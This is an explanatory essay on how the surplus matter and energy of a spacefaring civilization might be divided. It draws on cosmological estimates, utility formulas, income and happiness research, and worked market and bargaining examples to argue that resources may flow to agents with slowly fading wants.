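# Who Directs Surplus Resources When Most People Are Content With Little

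## What is the argument that the surplus goes to whoever wants it most?

Surplus resources are what remains once everyone has as much as they want for ordinary living. No society has yet had much of a surplus in this sense. A very rich civilization that could send probes to other stars would have an enormous one, nearly all of it matter and energy in distant space. Writers on the long-term future have asked who would decide what happens to it, and one answer is that it would go to whoever still wants more after most people have enough. Those agents would buy it, save up for it, settle it first, or acquire it under whatever rules then governed unowned things.

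### How big the surplus might be

Space is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up, so most of the galaxies in the observable universe are already out of reach even for a light signal sent today. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the boundary at 16.5 billion light years. Within it lies the accessible universe, which holds about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those now observable. With 100 billion stars to a galaxy, a common estimate, that comes to

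20 billion × 100 billion = 2 × 10²¹ stars.

Divide these equally among 8 billion people and each person gets

(2 × 10²¹) ÷ (8 × 10⁹) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ stars,

or two and a half Milky Ways.

The star count is rough, and Ord gives a range of 10²¹ to 10²³. The astronomy paper *A Map of the Universe* puts the number of stars in the observable universe at about 6 × 10²². The accessible part has about 4.5% of that volume, so it should hold about 2.7 × 10²¹ stars, close to the figure above. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) uses a lower count of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ reachable stars. The number within reach also depends heavily on how fast probes travel. At a tenth of the speed of light, they get a tenth as far and, by Ord's estimate, reach a thousandth as much matter, which cuts each person's share to 250 million stars.

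If civilization never leaves the Milky Way, the equal share drops to 12.5 stars. Most people would get even less under an unequal division. The online essay *If the stars were given out today* allots stars in proportion to present wealth, which it puts at 450 trillion dollars worldwide. Each dollar would bring 4.4 million stars if the whole accessible universe were divided, but a single star would cost about 4,500 dollars if only the Milky Way were. People with less than 10,000 dollars, about two-fifths of the population, would average 3% of a Milky Way each in the first case and 0.16 of a star in the second.

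Even 0.16 of a Sun would give one person some five trillion times the power that all of humanity uses now, since on Ord's figures the Sun puts out 4 × 10²⁶ watts and humanity uses about 12 trillion. Any of the estimated amounts would easily support ordinary living. The gap between twelve stars and 250 billion matters for wants that a single star would not come close to satisfying.

People could also take a very long time to agree on who owns what, as long as no one sets off before there is an agreement. The expansion of the universe carries about three galaxies a year out of reach, or one part in five billion of the total, so waiting a million years would lose only about 0.02%. This assumes the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion keeps accelerating.

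### Satiable, diminishing and linear wants

Whether anyone would have a use for such a large surplus depends on how the value of resources changes as a person gets more. Let x be the amount of resources someone devotes to a want, and U(x) the value they get from that amount.

A satiable preference is a want that more resources stop serving beyond some finite amount c. The simplest formula is a cap:

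U(x) = min(x, c).

Someone who wants the whole family housed, fed and healthy may be like this. Past c, another star adds nothing.

With merely diminishing returns, each further unit adds less than the one before, though it may never add nothing. The usual formula is logarithmic:

U(x) = k log x,

where k is the strength of the want. The next unit is worth about k/x, and every doubling adds the same amount.

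A linear preference makes twice the resources twice as good, however much one already has:

U(x) = ax.

A total utilitarian, who thinks the goodness of the world is the sum of the well-being in it, has roughly this kind of preference, since two galaxies can hold twice as many happy lives as one.

A logarithmic want, unlike a satiable one, never ends. A person with such a want and two and a half Milky Ways would still rather have five, and would gain as much from that doubling as from any earlier one. It is hard to believe that most people are like this. Eric Drexler notes in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that most people on $100,000 a year would care far more about doubling it than about getting $200 million instead of $100 million, although the two steps are equal on a logarithmic scale. Real wants may well fade faster than the formula implies.

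Even so, when wants are logarithmic, additional resources matter less and less, enough to change what is worth fighting over. In Drexler's example, two parties share a stock of resources that then grows a thousandfold. If each began with half, then half of the new total is worth ten doublings to either of them, and nine-tenths is worth 10.8. Seizing nine-tenths therefore adds less than one doubling to the ten that an even split would bring.

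So the argument about the surplus does not need most wants to end. It needs only that some fade more slowly than others. Take one person with R stars and two wants: a logarithmic one for her own comfort, and a linear one, much weaker, for happy lives elsewhere. If she spends x stars on comfort and the rest on happy lives, the total value to her is

k log x + a(R − x).

She does best to spend stars on comfort until the next one would be worth just as much spent on the linear want, which happens when k/x = a, or x = k/a. Every star beyond that goes to the linear want. Suppose k/a is one million, so that at the first star comfort matters to her a million times as much as the linear want. With a share of 2.5 × 10¹¹ stars, she spends a million on comfort and the other 99.9996% on the linear want, which she started out caring about less. If her share were only 12.5 stars, she would spend them all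 on comfort.

The want that saturates more slowly need not be linear. If its value grows as the square root of the stars spent on it, and the two wants are weighted equally (k = 1), comfort gets only 200,000 stars by the time the other want gets 10 billion. But two logarithmic wants of strengths k₁ and k₂ split any total in the ratio k₁ to k₂. If all of a population's wants were logarithmic, no want would take an ever-larger share as wealth grew.

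"Wants it most" therefore refers only to how much someone who already has many stars values the next one. A parent may want a child's health far more than a collector wants another galaxy, and still have no use for the galaxy.

### The premises

In steps, the argument runs:

1. Abundance arrives: a civilization gains control of far more resources than ordinary living takes.
2. Most wants fade fast as resources grow.
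3. Some agents have wants that fade slowly or not at all.
4. Resources can change hands, or agents can claim the ones that nobody owns.
5. So most of the surplus ends up serving the slowest-fading wants.

Abundance depends on physics and engineering, and it could begin long before anyone leaves the solar system. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, about six doublings, 5% of it would pay everyone on Earth 40,000 dollars a year. They also estimate that the reachable stars could support something like 10³⁵ biological human lives over the remaining lifespan of the universe. But if the population grows until each person has only enough to subsist, no surplus remains. Deliberately filling the galaxies with people, because someone thinks more happy lives are better, is different because it is one possible use of the surplus.

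The claims about wants are also empirical, though they concern minds that mostly do not exist yet. The claim that some wants fade slowly is easy to accept, since it requires only a few agents with such wants, and some people already hold moral views on which value grows linearly with resources. The claim about everyone else is shakier, because it rests on what people want now, given their current wealth and what they can currently buy.

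Whether resources move to the people who want them most depends on institutions. If the law gave everyone an equal share of the stars and banned selling them, people with satiable wants would keep most of the stars and might leave them idle. Under first possession, the rule that an unowned thing belongs to whoever takes control of it first, eager claimants could get stars without buying them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, is the fullest statement so far of the argument that the surplus goes to whoever wants it most. It raises the danger that a majority might also ban uses of resources that it does not care for but a minority values highly. The woman with two wants depends less on institutions. She needs secure ownership of her stars but no trading partner, since she can decide on her own to move them from one want to the other.

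Forethought accepts that most resources would go to the slowest-fading preferences, provided that people deliberately decide how to use the cosmos. Competition among settlers could instead determine the outcome without anyone choosing it.

People who want little can still do well under this conclusion, because they can have nearly everything they want for a tiny fraction of the total. Bostrom and colleagues recommend a policy based on this, which they call "epsilon-magnanimity". A very rich world should guarantee some small share to every value that takes few resources to satisfy and that nobody objects to except on grounds of cost. They argue that in such a world, whether a rich state gives away 0.1% or 10% of its income matters less than whether it gives anything at all.

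### Where the idea came from

The parts of the argument appeared separately. In 2012 Carl Shulman, who writes on the long-term future, compared a civilization that wants happy lives with one that wants only to spread. He argued that the first could colonize almost as fast as the second and pursue its real aim afterwards. In 2013 Paul Christiano argued that natural selection favours patience rather than selfishness, so influence should shift towards people who care about the distant future. Both were writing about how agents come to hold resources.

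The point about what people want resources for comes from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which suggested that most people would take one galaxy for certain over a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies. A utilitarian with linear preferences would be indifferent, because the expected amount is the same. Ordinary selfish preferences therefore looked "relatively resource-satiable". Bostrom used this to argue that everyone has reason to favour sharing the gains from advanced AI widely, but did not predict who would end up with the remainder. He added two qualifications. Many people care about rank, and no quantity of galaxies can put everyone at the top. Future technology might also let people buy things that no billionaire can buy today, such as a life a thousand times longer, in which case extra wealth would stay useful to selfish people up to a much higher level than it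 does now.

Moorhouse and MacAskill brought these arguments together in August 2025 for Forethought, a research organisation. They considered the hopeful version, in which people satisfy their selfish wants first and then spend the rest on doing good. They agreed that abundance would probably raise the share of resources spent altruistically, but denied that the slowest-fading wants must be altruistic. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want 2,000 blissful copies of themselves. Others might collect galaxies, build ever more shrines to themselves, or want more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival has. Each of these wants can be as linear as a utilitarian's, so the formula U(x) = ax can describe any of them.

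Forethought's later essay *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) complicates the view that the surplus is contested only by a few people with strong wants. A moral public good is something that many people value for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. People who care only a little about such goods, and would each spend their money on themselves if acting alone, may all be better off if they agree to fund them together. Many people with weak wants might then direct more of the surplus than their individual spending would suggest.

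### How few people it would take

Suppose that everyone starts with an equal share of the accessible universe and that 1% of 8 billion people have linear wants, meaning they value each extra star as much as the last. Suppose the other 99% each keep a thousand stars and trade the rest for things they value more. Together they keep about four billionths of the total, and the 80 million people who want more direct an average of 250 Milky Ways each. The values of that 1% would matter far more than everyone else's to anyone who judges the future by the total amount of good or harm in it.

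It is much harder to say who would be in such a minority. Forethought roughly guesses that if one person in N has altruistic preferences, altruists will make up about 10 in N of the people with approximately linear preferences of any kind. This assumes that about one person in ten values extra resources almost as much however many they already have. On that guess, if one person in a thousand were an altruist of this sort, altruists would be 1% of the people with approximately linear preferences, and the other 99% would want resources for other reasons.

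## Are most people's wants really satiable?

The guess that about one person in ten has approximately linear preferences is not based on any survey. But researchers have asked people how much money they would like, tracked how happiness changes with income, and looked at what the rich do with money they do not spend. Most of their results support the premise that people want additional wealth less as they get richer. The evidence that people ever stop wanting more is weaker, and all of it involves amounts of wealth far smaller than a star.

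### How much money people say they want

*Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants* (Bain and Bongiorno, 2022) reports the most direct test. The researchers asked 7,860 people to imagine their "absolutely ideal life" and say how much money they would want in it. They framed the question as an imaginary lottery because people might ask for less if they were thinking about the work or the risk of getting rich (Bain, 2022, *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*). Every prize had the same odds, and the prizes rose in tenfold steps from $10,000 to $100 billion, which would have made the winner the richest person in the world.

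In 86% of the countries studied, most people thought $10 million or less would be enough. In India and Russia, most chose $1 million or less. The share who chose the top prize ranged from 8% in some countries to 39% in others. In the United States, by contrast, most people wanted at least 95 million euros, according to CORDIS's *So you want to be very rich?*

Since the odds were equal, choosing a larger prize did not lower the chance of winning it. Someone whose satisfaction grows with the logarithm of their wealth should therefore have chosen the $100 billion, because a logarithm never stops rising. Choosing $10 million implies more than that extra money matters less and less. Taken literally, the choice means that the person has no use for the other $99.99 billion, even to give away. Some people surely did not mean it that literally, and may have thought that great wealth brings trouble,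 not wanted to look greedy, or worked out what a comfortable life costs.

A person with logarithmic wants would also choose the top prize, as would a person who had no use for anything beyond a trillion dollars. The 8% to 39% who chose it are therefore better read as a rough upper limit on the share of people with linear wants for what money now buys. Those who chose the top prize put more weight on power, success and independence than others did. Bain reports that they were also more likely to say they would use the money to help others, although they did not rank helping others higher among their values.

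The economist Richard Easterlin had reached the opposite conclusion from an American survey that ran from 1975 to 1991. It asked people which of ten goods, such as a second car and a vacation home, they had and which they wanted. Easterlin found that as incomes rose, people went on wanting about two more goods than they owned. Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, analyzed the full dataset of 11,865 people and found that about a third had no unmet wants, and that people with higher incomes had fewer unmet wants. Reviewers objected that ten goods cannot cover everything a person might want. Bain replies, in *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, that Easterlin used the same list, and that only about half the respondents said they wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average. This is a fair answer to Easterlin, but the short list weakens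 both results, because a family that owns all ten goods may still want a yacht.

### Whether happiness levels off

If wants ended at some income, happiness might stop rising there too. In *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, Kahneman and Deaton (2010) used more than 450,000 responses to a daily survey of Americans. Respondents answered yes or no when asked if they had felt happiness, enjoyment, worry or sadness during much of the day before. Average emotional well-being rose with the logarithm of income up to about $75,000 a year and then levelled off. Matthew Killingsworth later had 33,391 employed American adults use their phones to rate how they felt on a continuous scale, typically three times a day for several weeks. Their average happiness kept rising with log income well past $200,000.

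Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked on their disagreement together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) found a plateau in the phone data, but only among the least happy 15 to 20%. At the 15th percentile of happiness, each unit of log income was associated with 1.90 more points out of 100 up to $100,000, but only 0.34 above that, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. At the 30th percentile the slope hardly changed above $100,000, and among the happiest people it grew steeper. The three researchers think the earlier yes-or-no questions missed the rise among happier people because most people were already giving the best possible answers and could not report being happier.

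Even the smaller plateau is doubtful. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that the joint analysis assumed a break at $100,000 and allowed happiness to jump there. When Arslan fitted a curve without assuming a break, it did not fit clearly better than a straight line, and there were few data above $200,000. Derlin, Keldenich and Knabe (2026), in *Connecting the dots*, found that a plateau in the same data at $200,000 disappeared when the model ruled out sudden jumps. The best-fitting bend then moved to about $500,000, with only one income bracket above it. In *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing*, two algorithms that could have fitted a plateau at any income followed the logarithmic curve instead. Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, found no point of satiation in several datasets, using several definitions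 of "basic needs".

Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires* describes how Killingsworth later compared more than 33,000 American workers with two groups from older studies, one of millionaires and one from the Forbes list of the wealthiest Americans. Low earners averaged just above 4 out of 7 for life satisfaction, and the wealthy averaged close to 6. The gap between the wealthy and middle earners was nearly three times the gap between middle and low earners. But the data on the very rich are limited. CBS News gives the assets of the extremely rich in the study as $3 million to $7.9 million, and the Forbes group was 49 people from the 1983 list.

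All these studies compare different people, and happier people may earn more because they are happier. Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers' conclusions*, object that such data cannot show what a larger income would do for any particular person. Oparina, Clark and Layard (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox at 50*, used Gallup data on more than 1.5 million people and found that a doubling of income goes with about 0.4 more points on a ladder from 0 to 10, or 0.3 with other things held equal. They note that the first figure is close to the results of studies of identical twins in China and lottery winners in Sweden, and those studies are better evidence on cause.

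So happiness does not clearly stop rising at any income researchers have studied, but each further dollar adds less of it. That fits the premise that wants fade, and counts against a hard cap at a few million dollars. But this pattern cannot continue indefinitely. An equal share of the accessible universe would supply enough power to double a person's present use about 115 times. If each doubling added 0.3 points, that person would rise more than 34 points on a ten-rung ladder. Either the gain from each doubling eventually shrinks, or people change what they mean by the top rung.

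### How fast the value of money falls

Economists describe the fading of wants with a single number, η, the elasticity of the marginal utility of income. If income rises by 1%, the value of one more dollar falls by about η%. When η is 1, value is logarithmic. For any other η, the gain from having x times one's present income is

U(x) = (x^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η).

Utility has an upper limit only when η is above 1. At η = 1.5, the formula becomes 2(1 − 1/√x), which approaches 2 but never reaches it as x grows. Quadrupling income brings half of the total possible gain, and multiplying it by 100 brings 90%. More income always adds something, but a want like this behaves almost exactly like one that can be fully satisfied.

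*Non identical quadruplets* (Groom and Maddison, 2015) estimated η for the United Kingdom in four ways, including from how income tax falls on rich and poor and from how people answer well-being surveys. Its best estimate was 1.5, with a margin of error that excluded 1, the British Treasury's official figure at the time. *The Marginal Utility of Income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2008) found values between 1.19 and 1.34 using six happiness surveys that together covered more than 50 countries. At 1.25, the ceiling is further off, and reaching 90% of the possible gain takes ten thousand times one's present income, which is still tiny compared with the resources of a star.

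The value of η affects how much of a large estate its owner spends on comfort. The woman with a logarithmic want for comfort and a much weaker linear want for something else spent a million stars on comfort. If her want for comfort faded at η = 1.5 instead, she would spend ten thousand.

Whether η is above 1 is uncertain. Oparina and colleagues found that a logarithmic curve fits the poorest three-quarters of the world well but underpredicts the well-being of most richer people, which would mean that the value of extra money falls a little more slowly at high incomes than the curve implies. Hammitt (2026) argues that every method of estimating such numbers needs strong assumptions. A happiness survey, for instance, yields a value for η only if the step from 6 to 7 is worth as much as the step from 7 to 8. Extending any of these curves from salaries to resources on the scale of galaxies requires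 a much bigger assumption.

### What the rich do with the money

If most people have no use for more than $10 million, it is odd that people who have far more keep accumulating. Karen Dynan, Jonathan Skinner and Stephen Zeldes, in *Do the Rich Save More?* (2004), used American household surveys to separate people with high lifetime incomes from people whose incomes were only temporarily high. Those with higher lifetime incomes saved a larger share of their income, with estimated rates rising from under 5% in the bottom fifth of the income distribution to over 40% in the top twentieth.

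Saving alone fits satiable wants rather well, since a person who has run out of things to buy will save by default. But satiation does not explain why such people keep working and investing, or why they spend down their fortunes so slowly in old age. In *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, Christopher Carroll argued that saving for later consumption, their own or their heirs', could not explain the behavior of the richest households. The simplest explanation he could find was that they want wealth for its own sake, or for the power and status it brings while unspent. In his model, the value of holding an extra dollar falls more slowly than the value of spending it, so people keep a larger share of each extra dollar as they get richer. The argument about the surplus leads to the same prediction for a person with a share of the stars.

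Saving might also depend on relative rather than absolute wealth. *Relative income and its relationship with mental health in UK employees* describes an old hypothesis that people decide how much to save and spend mainly by comparing themselves with others. If that is right, the habits of today's rich are a poor guide to how people would behave if everyone were rich.

The lottery answers and the saving rates conflict less than they seem to. The lottery respondents described a life with today's goods in mind, and most of them could not think what else they would buy, while the savers kept money they did not need for buying things. Neither source covers amounts above about $100 billion, which is one part in 4,500 of the world's present wealth. The Sun puts out trillions of times the power that humanity uses. At that scale, the important question is whether people have any want that more resources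 would keep serving.

### Rank and power

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes divided human needs into those we feel whatever our neighbours have and those we feel only because satisfying them puts us above our neighbours. He expected growth to satisfy the first kind within a century, but thought the second might have no limit. Fred Hirsch later called the objects of such wants positional goods. Growth cannot give everyone a house overlooking empty land, for example, or the top job in a profession. The economist Robert Frank compared spending on these goods to an arms race, in which each person's purchase raises what the others must spend to keep their place.

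The evidence that people care about rank is strong. *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being* (Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown, 2026) analysed Gallup data on more than 90,000 people in 109 countries. In 80% of the countries, a person's place in the national income order predicted well-being better than income itself did. Moving from the bottom to the top was associated with about one extra point in life evaluation, and once the model included rank, income in dollars added no detectable predictive power. The result depends on how the model is set up. Income predicted well-being again when the model left out differences between countries in things such as health spending, and rank no longer did when income was adjusted for household size.

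If people care strongly about rank, that would also explain why richer people are happier at any given time, yet rich countries, as Oparina and colleagues found, do not reliably become happier as they grow.

Wants for rank fit none of the usual formulas. If everyone's holdings grow a thousandfold, nobody moves up, and whoever already owns the most gains no rank from another galaxy. But the contest has no natural end. Two people who each want the larger monument could use up any amount of matter and still finish in the same order. Both would do better to agree on monuments a hundredth of the size, which would preserve the order and free 99% of the material, though they might not be able to trust each other to keep the agreement.

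Concern with rank could also keep stars off the market. If people judge one another by how many stars they own, a person with no other use for hers still loses standing when she sells. That would leave much of the surplus idle with people who are otherwise content. But people can also compete at chess or in generosity, and concern with income rank varies a lot from place to place. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues found that the link between rank and well-being was more than three times as strong in the most materialistic countries, and about 80% weaker where civic engagement was highest.

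Power over other people is limited as long as the number of people is fixed, since nobody can control more than everyone. Owning a remote galaxy adds little to that power. But if an owner can create new people to rule, there is no such limit, and the desire for power becomes as linear as any want in the next group.

### Long life, copies and collections

Very long life is perhaps the most ordinary want that might be linear. Anyone who wants to be alive next year, and expects to feel the same then, seems to want as many years as they can get. A mind needs a steady supply of usable energy, so a person who runs on P watts and owns a store of E joules can live for

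T = E / P

seconds. Twice the energy buys twice the years. The Sun will give off something like 10⁴⁴ joules over its lifetime, and a human body runs on about 100 watts. If someone could store all that energy without loss, it would keep one person alive for about 3 × 10³⁴ years. A galaxy of 100 billion such stars would provide 3 × 10⁴⁵ years, and a thousand galaxies a thousand times as many. On this reckoning, owning one galaxy where someone else owns a thousand means dying a thousand times sooner, which is a more serious matter than having fewer luxuries.

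The arithmetic holds only if people die from running out of energy. Suppose a person also has a one-in-a-billion chance each year of dying by accident or violence. Then her expected lifespan cannot exceed a billion years, and a single star provides 10²⁵ times the energy she can expect to use. Extra resources would help her only by making her safer, for example through backup copies in distant places, and there is no reason to think that her safety would increase in proportion to the number of galaxies she has.

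Distance also limits how much of what a person claims they can use, even over a long life. Someone who wants to live off a thousand galaxies must bring their matter home before the expansion of space carries it out of range. A probe can reach the outermost part of the accessible universe, but it can never bring anything back.

The value of a longer life also depends on whether a person values later years as much as earlier ones. With a pure time preference of 0.1% a year, meaning that each year counts for 0.1% less only because it comes later, an endless life is worth no more than a thousand years of the present. Someone who grew tired of living would reach a limit for a different reason. A person's want for life is linear only if they value the year 10⁴⁰ as much as next year, and people's ordinary impatience suggests that few do now.

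Copies of oneself avoid most of these difficulties. They can all live at once, each in its own galaxy, so nobody has to move matter home and an accident kills only one of them. In Forethought's example about moral public goods, every person has a quickly satiated want for food, shelter and luxuries, and a linear want for simulations of themselves or of people who live according to their own culture. The essay also gives a reason to doubt that the linear want would dominate at great wealth. Present behaviour fits people who spend a fixed fraction of their resources on each kind of good, and such people would keep spending the same share on comfort however rich they became.

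Whether people would want billions of copies of themselves depends on how they would think of the copies. If they see a copy as a continuation of themselves, a second identical one may seem to add nothing. If the copies differ enough to be worth having, they start to look like relatives, and most people want only a family's worth of relatives. But some people have always wanted as many descendants as possible, and for them a galaxy of near-copies might be an obvious use of resources.

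The desire to collect things doesn't depend on a theory of personal identity. Someone may want to collect galaxies, no two of which are alike, the way other people collect stamps. A complete set could satisfy that person, but it would contain about 20 billion galaxies. If one person in a million were such a collector, there would be 8,000 of them, and giving each a million galaxies would take 40% of the accessible universe. Even if very few people have this desire, it may determine how the surplus is used.

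### Would contented people stay contented?

People might report modest wants only because they have never had the chance to want anything larger. *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* (2026) describes the well-known tendency for expectations and desires to rise with income. But Bain and Bongiorno found that limited and unlimited ideals of wealth were unrelated to a country's economic development, and within countries they did not vary meaningfully with a person's socioeconomic status. Wealth alone therefore does not seem to make people insatiable, at least across the range from poor to rich that exists today. Culture and age matter more. Younger people were more likely to want the maximum, and in the older American data the share who wanted great wealth rose between the 1970s and the 1990s.

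Future changes could be much larger. Forethought expects that some people would stay basically human, others would enhance their bodies, and others would upload their minds to computers and then alter themselves. With advanced AI, each person could also run billions of simulated reflections, each equivalent to millions of years of thought. People who agree today might not agree after such changes. Much of their agreement concerns things like health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose. Once people had as much of those as they could use, they would have to decide what else they wanted.

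Reflection could make people's wants more or less satiable. Someone who concludes that a happy life matters equally wherever it occurs has acquired a linear want, with no obvious point at which to stop acting on it. Someone else might conclude that wanting more was a habit left over from scarcity, and use technology to remove the desire.

Wants can also grow enormously without becoming endless. Suppose enhancement turned every person into a mind that needed a million stars to be content. Eight billion such minds would use 8 × 10¹⁵ stars, or about four millionths of the stars in the accessible universe. To use up the surplus, the average person would have to want 250 billion stars. Larger wants would therefore undermine the premise only if many people came to want a galaxy's worth of stars or had no limit at all.

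Even a slow drift could eventually make most people unsatiable. If one satiable person in a thousand became unsatiable each century and none changed back, half would have changed after about 69,000 years. Humanity could put off dividing the galaxies for far longer, a million years, and lose almost nothing. If unsatiable people changed back at the same rate, the population would settle at half satiable and half unsatiable.

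The timing of this change then matters a great deal. If most people acquire linear wants before anyone has traded, few will be eager to sell, and a small minority can no longer buy up the galaxies for very little. The surplus stays roughly as it was first divided, and its use depends on how much each person received and what they came to want. If the change comes later, people who sold their stars cheaply will find that they need them after all. Someone who suspects that her wants might change therefore has a reason to keep her stars now, even if she has no use for them yet.

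## How would resources pass from people who want little to people who want much?

Someone who has no use for distant stars can still trade them to a buyer who has something she wants. Neither side has to be generous or change its values. A small worked example of a market shows how much could be sold this way and how little the sellers might receive.

### A market with a thousand people

Suppose a thousand people each own one unit of near resources (matter and energy close to Earth) and one unit of distant resources (a share of faraway galaxies). Of these, 990 care mostly about life near home and spend 0.1% of their budget on distant resources, whatever the price. The other ten spend 90% of theirs. Fixed shares like these correspond to logarithmic wants, so nobody in this market is satiated or has a linear want.

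Let a near unit cost 1 and a distant unit cost p. Each person's property is then worth 1 + p, and together they spend

(990 × 0.001 + 10 × 0.9)(1 + p) = 9.99(1 + p)

on distant resources. The 1,000 distant units cost 1,000p in total. The price settles where the two amounts are equal:

9.99(1 + p) = 1,000p

p = 9.99 ÷ 990.01 ≈ 0.0101.

One near unit therefore buys about 99 distant ones. Each of the ten ends up with 0.9(1 + p)/p, or about 90, distant units and keeps a tenth of a near unit. The ten's combined share of all distant units rises from 1% to about 90%. Each of the 990 keeps a tenth of a distant unit and ends up with 0.999(1 + p), or about 1.009, near units, which is just under 1% more than they started with.

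Everyone gains, but the ten gain far more. By their own standards, each of the 990 does as well as if they had received 0.7% more of both kinds of resource, and each of the ten does as well as if they had received 46 times as much of both.

The result is very sensitive to the small share that the majority spends on distant resources:

| Share of budget the 990 spend on distant resources | Price of a distant unit | Share of distant resources the ten end up with | Gain in near resources for each of the 990 |
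|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.009 | 99% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.010 | 90% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 0.019 | 48% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 0.121 | 8% | 0.9% |

Because the majority is 99 times as large as the minority, it keeps more than half of the galaxies even if its members spend only 1% of their budgets on them. A tiny minority would buy nearly everything only if most people hardly cared about distant resources at all, not just less than the minority does.

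The sellers' gain is the same in every row because it all comes from the ten near units that the buyers own. Even if the buyers gave up all ten, each seller would get only 1.01% more. Sellers gain more when there are more buyers, or richer ones. With a hundred eager buyers instead of ten, the price rises to 0.10 and each seller gains about 10%. If the original ten buyers stopped competing and bid jointly, the best price for them to offer would be about 0.007, and each seller's gain would fall to 0.6%.

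### What a galaxy might cost

In 2026 Thomas Kwa tried to put such a price into dollars. If someone auctioned off the faraway galaxies, Kwa guessed, an average one would cost the equivalent of $250 to $25,000 invested in the stock market today. The upper figure assumes that the 20 billion accessible galaxies are together worth as much as everything people now own, about $500 trillion:

$500 trillion ÷ 20 billion = $25,000.

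Counting only the $260 trillion or so that people could readily invest gives $13,000. The lower figure is 1% of the upper one and is based more on politics than on demand. Kwa expects that if the galaxies sold for less than 1% of the world's wealth, whoever held power centuries later would call the auction unfair and undo it.

The market in the worked example gives the lower figure because all the distant resources in it are worth about 1% as much as all the near ones. For a galaxy to sell for $25,000, distant resources would have to be worth as much as near ones, which happens only if half of all spending goes on them. That would require either very widespread interest in galaxies or a few enthusiasts who own about half of the world's wealth. If most people want little, prices near the bottom of Kwa's range are more likely.

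On these figures, a millionth of the accessible universe, or 20,000 galaxies, would cost between $5 million and $500 million. One reader estimated the price at about $20 million but thought altruists should not save up for galaxies, because they could find donations that do a hundred times as much good.

All of this assumes that money invested today keeps its share of the world's wealth until the auction, which several readers doubted. Inattentive owners tend to lose their wealth to the people who manage it or to revolutionaries, and over very long periods new owners dilute the shares of old ones. Capital earns a return today because production needs it, but production might stop needing it once machines can build almost anything from raw matter and information. Kwa accepted a related worry that if most people cannot invest at the average rate of return, the very rich or AI systems could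 own so many galaxies that few other people would have even one.

Many galaxies would also sell for much more or less than the average price. Nothing can return from the outermost galaxies, so buyers who want to stay in touch with the rest of civilization would pay more for nearby ones.

### Bargaining between two camps

People might divide the cosmos by negotiation instead of by auction. The online essay *Stratified Utopia*, from October 2025, describes a future in which "mundane" values, such as raising children and seeing friends, get the resources near Earth, while "exotic" values, such as maximizing total well-being, get the distant galaxies. Let x be the fraction of near resources that goes to the exotic side, and y the fraction of distant ones. In the essay's example the mundane side values the outcome at

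100(1 − x) + (1 − y),

and the exotic side values it at

x + 100y.

The mundane side values nearby resources a hundred times as much as distant ones, and the exotic side has the opposite preference. If they fail to agree, they split everything equally, and each side gets a value of 50.5 out of a possible 101. If the mundane side takes everything nearby and the exotic side takes everything distant, each gets 100.

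The two best-known rules for predicting or recommending a bargain both lead to complete separation. The Nash solution is the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over the fallback. With complete separation, that product is 49.5 × 49.5, or about 2,450. If the mundane side kept a tenth of the distant resources, it would be 49.6 × 39.5, or about 1,959. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Because the two sides' positions are symmetric, that means equal gains, and only complete separation provides equal gains without waste.

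The equal fallback matters a great deal. Suppose instead that the exotic side starts with 1% of each kind of resource, like the ten buyers in the worked market. It still gives up everything near, but the Nash solution now awards it the y that maximizes

(1.01 − y)(100y − 1.01),

which is about 51% of the distant resources. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives almost the same answer. In an open market with these same values, the minority would get all of them. Individual sellers undercut one another until the price is barely above the lowest that any of them would accept, whereas a majority that negotiates as one body can hold out for more. People who want little therefore have a reason to sell together, if they want anything that a better deal would bring.

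It also matters when people bargain, as Forethought points out. Take the woman whose desire for more comfort fades as she gets it, but whose desire for more happy lives elsewhere does not. She would settle for modest comforts if she bargained while poor, but once she was rich, satisfying her would take as many resources as satisfying any utilitarian.

The author of *Stratified Utopia* expects the same separation to come about in other ways, for instance under a single ruler who holds both kinds of value, or even through war, because each side would fight hardest for what it valued most. One reader replied that a war would more likely leave everything to the winner. The essay puts the overall chance of such a future at about 5%, by multiplying rough guesses for four premises:

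1. Resources go to whoever values them most (75%).
2. Mundane and exotic values have comparable influence when the division takes place (50%).
3. They still want different resources at that time (45%).
4. The division lasts (30%).

The author calls this multiplication naive and the numbers easy to change. Much of the pessimism comes from the last premise, since the other three multiply to about 17%. The second premise could fail if AI systems with alien goals also bid for the stars and drove up the price. The third could fail if people with limited wants told their AI systems to make as much money as possible, which would turn a preference that could be satisfied into an open-ended objective.

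The essay also considers whether alien civilizations could leave humanity with too little to share. It cites a model in which humanity would control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies before meeting another civilization. Even 100,000 galaxies would provide more than a million stars for each person now alive, so aliens would make distant resources scarcer but would not leave people short of what they need for ordinary living.

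Some conflicts do not fit the scheme because both sides want the same place, and even galaxies of extra resources could not supply a second one. The author's example is the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, where some people would mourn if no one ever rebuilt the Jewish temple and others would mourn the loss of the mosque that now stands there.

### Paying someone who wants nothing more

The sellers discussed so far all want more near resources. A fully satiated person gains nothing from any payment, so she has no reason either to sell her galaxies or to keep them.

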